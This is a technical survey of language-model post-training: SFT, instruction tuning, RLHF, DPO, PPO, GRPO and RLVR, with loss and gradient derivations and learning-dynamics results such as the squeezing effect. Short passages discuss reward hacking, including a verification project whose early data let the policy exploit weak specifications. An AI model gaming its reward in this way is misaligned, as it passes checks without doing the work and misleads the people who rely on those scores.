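# Supervised finetuning, instruction tuning and RLHF compared: training dynamics, noise and convergence

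## The three training methods and how they are related

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Developers then use supervised finetuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn it into a model that answers requests. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to copy example answers. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

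In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used all three methods to train InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3. They finetuned GPT-3 on written answers to about 13,000 varied prompts, fitted a reward model to human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

The methods usually come in that order because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most of the later stages cannot run on a model that does not yet follow instructions. So comparing "SFT" with "RLHF" often means comparing a model with its own later version, which has had more training as well as different training.

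### A pretrained model as a policy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these probabilities along the way:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a language model as a policy in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, where the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and a finished answer is one run through the task. Training can only move probability from some answers to others.

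A pretrained model may handle a question badly. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", and a likely continuation is "What is the capital of Germany?", then the same question about Italy, because the prompt looks like the start of a list. Each method below has to move probability from that list to an answer.

### Supervised finetuning

Under SFT, a person or another model supplies the answer, say "The capital of France is Paris." The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to this answer, averaged over a dataset $D$ of prompts and answers:

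$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token of the answer contributes its own term. The loss is 4.6 if the policy gives the answer a probability of 1 in 100 and 0.69 if the probability is 1 in 2. It reaches zero only if the policy produces that exact answer every time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions without any reward. The formula has no term for the quality of any other answer, so a good paraphrase and the wrong answer "Lyon" both lose probability to the demonstration, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

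Finetuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but Lambert explains that it differs in the text, the step size (ten to a hundred times smaller) and the treatment of the prompt. Trainers usually mask the prompt, which means that its tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss, so the model learns to predict answers rather than questions.

### Instruction tuning: the same loss on other data

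Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They gathered 62 existing natural language processing (NLP) datasets, covering tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment classification, and wrote ten templates for each that put the task into words. For example, a French translation pair became a request to translate the sentence. They then finetuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained on a similar collection.

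Neither project used a new loss, so if instruction tuning converges at a different speed from narrow SFT, or leads to less forgetting, the cause must be the data or how the trainer prepared them. The breadth of the data is the obvious candidate. Wei and colleagues found that results on task types absent from training generally improved as they added more types to the mixture, and that training on the same examples without the instructions worked much less well.

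The number of examples also matters, partly because it sets how often the model sees each one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained for five passes over a set of 1,000 examples and one pass over a set of 150,000. At their batch size of 64, that comes to roughly 80 and 2,300 updates respectively, so two instruction tuning runs can differ about thirtyfold in length.

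Answer length also affects how much each example counts in training, though less visibly. The usual loss averages over all answer tokens, so a 300-token essay has a hundred times the weight of a three-token class label. A dataset that covers many tasks can therefore be dominated by the few that have long answers.

Prompt masking is the only property that changes the formula itself. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights. The conventional setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the answer) never had the best average score in any of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55 percent on average. These results could partly be due to chance. If all 35 settings were equally good and scores varied slightly at random, any given setting would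 miss first place in all fifteen pairings about two times in three, and the best of the 35 would always look better than a setting fixed in advance. Still, six of the fifteen gains exceeded 10 percent, which is probably too much for luck alone to explain. Masking therefore seems to matter a good deal for some models and datasets, and two studies that mask differently have trained on slightly different objectives.

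The term "instruction tuning" also covers two different kinds of data. FLAN and T0 learned from NLP datasets that researchers had built for automatic scoring. InstructGPT learned from answers that contractors wrote by hand, mostly to prompts written by contractors and otherwise to prompts from OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of the customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each NLP collection, and human raters preferred the model trained on the 13,000-prompt demonstration set to each of the resulting models. Present-day instruction data mostly resemble the demonstrations in form, though other models now write many of the answers. Lambert describes the set for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, as about a million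 mainly synthetic examples.

### RLHF: comparisons, a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF uses human judgments of which answer is better, rather than a correct answer to each prompt. For the prompt about France's capital, a rater might see "Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris." and choose the second. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

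The next step fits a reward model to these choices. It is typically a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater picks one answer over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

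$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts stand for the chosen and the rejected answer. A lead of 1 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the rater actually made:

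$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, stresses that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 5 on a plot of reward against training time means nothing on its own.

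In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score while holding the policy near a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those the raters saw. If a policy produces very different answers, it can get high scores for bad ones.

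KL divergence is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose only two answers exist, a short one and a long one. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives 0.9 to the long one and 0.1 to the short one. The divergence of the policy from the reference is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$, while the divergence of the reference from the policy is 0.51. If the policy drops the short answer altogether, the first divergence rises only to 0.69, but the second becomes infinite. RLHF penalises the first, so the penalty is modest when a policy abandons a type of answer but large when it produces things that the reference model would almost never write.

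### PPO and GRPO

The objective above does not say how to change the weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, weights each sampled action by its advantage $A$, which is how much better things turned out than expected. Positive advantages make the action more likely and negative ones make it less likely. PPO also limits how far a single batch of answers can push the policy, by maximising

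$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20 percent more likely than when the policy sampled it. The expectation comes from a second network of similar size, the value network, which predicts at each token how well the answer will score.

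*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, four answers with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whereas PPO can give some tokens in an answer a positive advantage and others a negative one. Standard PPO for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while standard GRPO adds it directly to the loss.

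Much recent work pairs GRPO with automatically checked answers, but the algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that GRPO brought a model closer to human preferences, and according to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team used PPO with rewards for correct answers.

### DPO, and where the training answers come from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but skips both the reward model and the sampling. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a known formula in terms of the reward, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns that formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, it gives

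$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since training began. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.693 on every pair. The loss falls as the chosen answer's $\Delta$ increases relative to the rejected answer's. For the French prompt, it falls when the full sentence becomes more likely relative to the bare "Paris."

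DPO has the same goal as RLHF but, like SFT, it trains on a fixed set of answers. Zhao and colleagues divide the field mainly by where the training answers come from. Training is on-policy if the current model has just produced the answers, and off-policy if they come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT, instruction tuning and ordinary DPO are off-policy, while RLHF with PPO or GRPO is on-policy.

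In practice, the distinction between fixed data and the model's own answers is a little blurred. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch, so by the last step the answers come from a slightly older policy, and the ratio $\rho$ corrects for the difference. The recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) includes preference data described as on-policy, in which some of the answers come from the SFT model that preference training starts from. Those answers are close to what the model would write at the start of training, but less so as it changes. DPO is therefore a useful test case, since the comparisons probably explain where it behaves like RLHF, and the fixed data may explain where it behaves like SFT.

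### Checked answers instead of human preferences

The Tülu 3 developers also named a further method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks whether the answer contains an expected word such as "Paris", compares a number with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. Much of the 2025 and 2026 evidence on how reinforcement learning behaves in language models comes from RLVR, and there are good reasons not to assume it applies equally to RLHF.

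Pass/fail rewards and reward models differ in how often they provide a learning signal. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, all advantages are zero and the reward provides no signal for that prompt. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $K$ answers contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$. With eight answers, that is 99 percent for a problem the policy solves half the time and 8 percent for one it solves once in a hundred tries. Many developers therefore discard problems that are too easy or too hard before training. A reward model hardly ever gives two different answers exactly the same score, so RLHF almost always has a signal. Some of that signal is false, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores and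 can turn small reward model errors into large advantages in a group of equally good answers.

The checker's reward is nearly exact, but only for what it checks. The formal verification project trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a written specification. In the first run, the model earned 53.9 percent of the possible reward on held-out problems. The researchers then filtered the data to favour specifications that matched the task, were not trivial and did not give away the solution. The next run of the same kind ended at 9.7 percent. Part of the drop came from harder problems, but the original data also contained many tasks that the policy could exploit.

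When the check is sound, developers can train with RLVR in ways that would not work with RLHF. Lambert reports that many RLVR projects drop the KL penalty and may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with one or two passes in standard instruction tuning. An RLHF run that did this would soon be fitting the reward model's mistakes. An RLVR finding that depends only on the model learning from its own samples therefore has a fair chance of holding for RLHF, but one that depends on long training without a penalty is much less likely to hold.

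## What a single update does to the model

SFT, RLHF and DPO all update the weights using the gradient of an answer's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that log-probability fastest. The methods differ in which answers they use and in the number they multiply each answer's gradient by.

### The gradients side by side

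The SFT loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations, so a step that lowers it moves the weights along

$$g_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning raises the expected score, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

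$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and a constant reward pushes the policy nowhere on average. If the number subtracted is the expected score, the weight becomes the advantage $A$:

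$$g_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

PPO and GRPO follow this formula on the first step of each batch, when the ratio $\rho$ is still 1 and clipping has no effect. The KL penalty adds nothing to the first update of a run, because the policy still equals the reference model.

Differentiating the DPO loss gives two terms of the same type:

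$$g_{\text{DPO}} = \beta(1-a)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big], \qquad a = \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

The factor $a$ starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the policy separates the two answers, so pairs it already separates well have little effect.

| Method | Source of the answers | Weight on the gradient of log-probability |
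|---|---|---|
| SFT, instruction tuning | A person or another model | 1 |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | $\beta(1-a)$ for the chosen answer, $-\beta(1-a)$ for the rejected one |
| PPO, GRPO | The current policy | The advantage, positive or negative |

### When SFT is a special case

The policy gradient is exactly the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers if the reward is 1 or 0 and the trainer subtracts no baseline, applies no KL penalty and does not divide by the spread of the scores. Under these conditions, right answers have a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this step by step from GRPO and uses it to shorten a model's reasoning, keeping only answers that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens.

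Another variant used the same loss and filter but trained on older answers. It sampled answers to 50 steps' worth of questions, trained on that fixed set, and repeated the cycle seven times. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this variant shortened the answers only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy, while the on-policy version shortened them quickly and kept its accuracy. So which version of the model wrote the answers can matter a lot, even when the loss is the same.

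If the answers come from somewhere else, the equality weakens to an inequality. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treat SFT as raising a lower bound on the expected reward. They assume a reward of 1 or 0 and a reference distribution, the source of the demonstrations, that covers everything the policy can write. With its constant written out, the bound is

$$J(\theta) \ge c\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \in D^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

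where $c$ is the reference's success rate and $D^+$ is its correct answers. It follows from the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$, applied to the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is exact only when that ratio is 1. If the reference succeeds 5 percent of the time and the policy makes every correct answer ten times as likely, the true success rate is 50 percent, but the bound guarantees only 16.5 percent. SFT therefore becomes a poorer stand-in for reinforcement learning as the policy moves away from the source of its data.

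There is also an identity that holds for any demonstration $y^*$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

On this reading, SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, weighted by the inverse of the demonstration's probability. The algebra is right, but on-policy training would have to sample the demonstration before learning from it. A model that gives each token of a 200-token demonstration a probability of 0.5 would produce it about once in $10^{60}$ attempts, so no real on-policy run would ever learn from it. The weighted reward also averages 1 under every policy, so SFT is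 not increasing a fixed reward. Wu and colleagues present the identity only as a theoretical way to view SFT.

They conclude from it that the inverse-probability weight makes SFT generalise poorly. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. After training on 100,000 worked maths solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6 percent on five benchmarks with DFT and 18.0 percent with ordinary SFT, up from 15.9 percent before training. But when Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, DFT lowered its score by 2.2 points, while SFT raised it by 2.0. A token with a low probability may be the fact that the model needs to learn, which would explain why shrinking its weight helped in maths and hurt in medicine. With 100,000 examples, however, DFT overtook SFT on the medical tests.

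### A target at every token or one score for the answer

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. At each position of a demonstration, SFT raises the logit of the demonstrated token by $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token, and lowers the logit of every other token by that token's own probability. LLaMA chooses from about 32,000 tokens at each position, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Deciphered*, and SFT always supplies the desired one.

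GRPO applies the same push at every position, but to the token the policy sampled, and multiplies every push by a single advantage. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths problem that asks how many primes below 30 are also odd. The correct answer is 9. One sampled answer lists the primes correctly but omits 29 in a later step, giving 8. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in that answer, including the correct list. Across many samples, the correct steps should be favoured over the mistake because they also appear in successful answers, but a single update can't distinguish between them.

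### A model with two answers

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a toy model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$. Let $z$ be the logit of the good answer and fix the other logit at 0, so that $p = \sigma(z)$. SFT trains on the good answer, and its gradient on $z$ is

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

For reinforcement learning, let the good answer score 1 and the bad one 0. With probability $p$ the policy writes the good answer, which has an advantage of $1-p$ and a log-probability gradient of $1-p$. Otherwise it writes the bad one, for which both numbers are $-p$. The average is

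$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in each group, so its average push equals the average spread. The table gives this average for groups of eight.

| $p$ | SFT, $1-p$ | Policy gradient, $p(1-p)$ | GRPO, groups of eight | SFT divided by policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.026 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.026 | 1.01 |

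On average, the SFT update is largest when the good answer is rare, while the policy gradient update is largest when the two answers are equally likely and almost vanishes when the good one is rare, because the policy hardly ever writes it. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, describe the same limit on the positive signal and treat SFT as a way around it, since the dataset supplies a correct answer every time. The difference when the good answer's probability $p$ is low affects how long training takes. Any single sampled update can be far from these averages.

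The ratio in the last column is $1/p$, the extra weight described by Wu and colleagues. DFT multiplies the SFT gradient by $p$, which turns it into the policy gradient. If a reward model replaces the checker, the policy gradient is also multiplied by the gap between the two scores, but GRPO's division cancels that gap.

In the toy model, $p$ is both the probability of the demonstration and the policy's success rate. In a real model the two can differ greatly, because a maths problem may have millions of acceptable solutions. A policy that solves such a problem 99 percent of the time may still give a negligible probability to the particular solution in the dataset. Reinforcement learning then has almost nothing left to correct, but SFT keeps pushing the model towards the wording of its demonstrations.

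Wen and colleagues multiplied the SFT gradient by one minus the success rate, which they estimated from two sampled answers per question. This gives less weight to prompts that the model already tends to answer correctly, whereas DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In the toy model the two rules are opposites, with weights of $1-p$ and $p$, yet both beat plain SFT on maths. With Wen and colleagues' rule, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.4 percent on MATH-500, against 52.2 percent with SFT. The model had scored 56.4 percent before finetuning, so most of that advantage came from avoiding the drop that SFT caused. Neither result shows that one particular weighting is the right fix for SFT.

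### How training on one answer changes others

So far, each update has affected only the answer it was computed on. But all answers share the same weights, so a change meant for one also moves the rest. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this side effect into three factors. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ on an example $(x_u, y_u)$, its log-probabilities on another input $x_o$ change by approximately

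$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the factors normalisation ($\mathcal{A}$, unrelated to the advantage), similarity ($\mathcal{K}$) and the prediction gap ($\mathcal{G}$).

- The prediction gap is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. For SFT it is the model's distribution minus the demonstrated token. It shrinks as the model learns the example.
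- Similarity compares how the logits on the two inputs respond to the weights. If the same weights matter for both, a step on one input has a large effect on the other. The technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- Normalisation converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. These must still describe probabilities that sum to 1, so some answers have to fall when others rise.

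Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike, but hardly affects predictions for digits with very different shapes. For language models, the similarity comparison covers the answer as well as the prompt. The same framework covers both SFT and DPO, but the prediction gap differs. The analysis assumes that steps are small and that the relative similarity between examples stays fairly stable during training.

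To test the framework, Ren and Sutherland finetuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared answers that the models never trained on, such as rephrasings, answers to other questions and random strings of words. They measured the log-probability of every answer every 25 updates.

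Under SFT, the demonstrated answers became more likely throughout. Rephrasings and even the rejected answers, which SFT never used, became slightly more likely at first and less likely later. This fits the theory, because the boost that similar answers get from a demonstration weakens as the model learns it, while normalisation keeps lowering the probability of everything else. Random strings of words, which barely resemble the demonstrations, became less likely from the start.

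When an answer from the training set was paired with the wrong question, its probability kept rising, though more slowly than that of the right answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that SFT encourages some hallucinations this way, because the model learns to use material from one answer when it responds to an unrelated question. The rise in probability is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show how often a model writes such an answer.

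### The squeezing effect

SFT only ever raises the answers it trains on. DPO and reinforcement learning also lower some, and lowering an answer has a less obvious effect on the others. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and apply one update of size 1 directly to their logits:

| Token | Before | After raising D | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
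| B | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Lowering D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.10. The rest comes from B and C, even though they were not penalised. A penalty on D raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so A's logit rises by 0.7 and C's by only 0.09. Normalisation then lowers the probability of the tokens whose logits rose least.

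Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, the probability of the penalised option always falls and that of the most likely of the other options always rises. The remaining probabilities usually fall too, and fall further if the distribution is already peaked or the penalised option was already unlikely. If the update penalises the most likely token instead, as in the last column, the distribution becomes flatter.

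Ordinary DPO is vulnerable to squeezing because both answers may come from people or other models, so the policy may give both a low probability. In the experiments, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all of the rephrasings became less likely during DPO. The rejected answers fell faster than the chosen ones, which widened the gap between them as the loss requires. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, whereas that of the chosen answers had risen only from −130 to −90 during SFT. A policy can therefore get better at ranking the two answers while mainly learning to repeat phrases it already made likely.

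Ren and Sutherland then tried to weaken the effect by training on both the chosen and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones would be more likely when DPO began. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, with a 47 percent win rate against the usual recipe. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude. The probabilities of the other answers also fell more slowly, as the theory predicts. The altered SFT stage used twice as many answers, so the win rate alone doesn't prove that less squeezing caused the improvement, but together with the slower fall in probability it is good evidence.

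### What researchers have tested on-policy

Ren and Sutherland expected on-policy training to be harmed less. They reasoned that a policy mostly generates answers it gives a high probability, so most penalties should resemble the last column of the table rather than the one before it. They did not test this prediction, and later experiments only partly support it.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of a single update most directly, using GRPO with automatically checked maths answers. For each question, they sampled eight answers, made one update, recorded how the likelihood of the correct answers had changed, and restored the original weights before the next question. Some correct answers gained almost nothing, and others became less likely. When they removed the negative advantages, which penalise wrong answers, many of the small gains grew several-fold, so the penalties had been limiting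 those gains.

The main cause here seems to be similarity between wrong and correct answers. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were almost right, or right answers in the wrong format, as in the example about primes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use a search tool, finds that wrong answers do the most harm to correct ones when the two are very similar or when the policy gave the wrong answers a low probability.

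Still, removing the penalties altogether did not help. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 percent on five maths benchmarks with full GRPO and 39.8 percent without negative advantages. The difference is weak evidence because half of it comes from one question on a 30-question exam. Deng and colleagues' method, which spares only the tokens in wrong answers that most resemble correct ones, reached 41.9 percent. It also beat GRPO on average in their four other comparisons, which is more convincing than any single difference.

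Other studies of training on problems with checkable answers disagree about whether penalties narrow the policy. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing limits what GRPO can discover, citing the fact that the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily during training. Squeezing could explain this, but so could the model reaching the limit of its ability. By contrast, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on penalties for wrong answers improved results for both few and many attempts, and that probability moved to other plausible answers.

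These findings are compatible if the effect of an update depends on which answer it penalises. In a simplified model, *e3* (2025) shows that penalising a wrong action with a high probability $p$ increases the entropy (how spread out the distribution is) by roughly $p^2$ when the alternatives are all unlikely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when there are several strong candidates, the probability taken from one goes mainly to the others. So penalising a common mistake can make alternatives more likely, while penalising a rare one tends to strengthen the answer the model already prefers. On-policy sampling makes penalties on rare answers less frequent but cannot rule them out.

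There is less evidence from training with a reward model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to answers that the policy samples and a reward model scores. It splits the similarity between two texts into one part that compares the model's internal representations of them and another that compares how those representations respond to the weights. Representations of different texts are similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. If no two representations point in opposing directions, the representation part of an update on a rewarded token raises that token more than any other in every context. Because the policy tends to sample tokens it already gives a high probability, Tomihari concludes that training makes the policy more confident.

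Tomihari's experiment used GRPO on Pythia-2.8B with scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. The entropy of the first token fell steadily during training, and the answers became less varied in meaning and style. The cause is less certain. If every answer earned the same positive reward, each update would raise the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but the updates would cancel on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the average update. A lasting rise in confidence must therefore come from differences in reward between answers or from chance in the sampling. Unlike Ren and Sutherland, Tomihari did not track the probabilities of rephrased, rejected and unrelated answers, so the fall in entropy does not show whether squeezing occurs in RLHF.

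## What each method converges to

A training run repeats updates like these thousands of times. Researchers say the run has converged when something stops changing, but they can mean three different things by this.

### Optimum, stationary point and plateau

An optimum is a policy that no other policy beats on the training objective. A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, so updates no longer move the model on average. A plateau is a stretch of training during which a measured score, such as reward or benchmark accuracy, stops improving.

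In the two-answer model from the previous section, the policy gradient is just as small when the good answer has a probability of 0.01 as when it has a probability of 0.99. A policy that almost always fails can therefore look as settled as one that almost always succeeds. A plateau in the score is even weaker evidence of convergence, because the score also levels off when the trainer shrinks the step size or when the test has no harder questions left.

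Stationary points and optima coincide under some restrictive assumptions. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that the SFT and DPO losses are convex (bowl-shaped) if training changes only the output layer. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) similarly show in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that every stationary point of the RLHF objective has the same value if the true reward is a linear function of fixed features, the policy has a matching form, and the prompts cover those features well enough. Their analysis also assumes that the policy is trained on the true reward rather than a learned reward model. Ordinary finetuning changes the features, so for a real model the optimum indicates where training is heading, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

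### SFT: the distribution of the demonstrations

Let $q$ be the distribution of demonstrated answers to a prompt. The SFT loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the policy equals $q$. The optimum is therefore the distribution of the demonstrations. If 60 percent of people answer the question about France with a full sentence and 40 percent with "Paris.", the best policy gives those answers in the same proportions, and its loss is 0.67 rather than zero. If 5 percent answer "Lyon", the best policy gives that answer 5 percent of the time.

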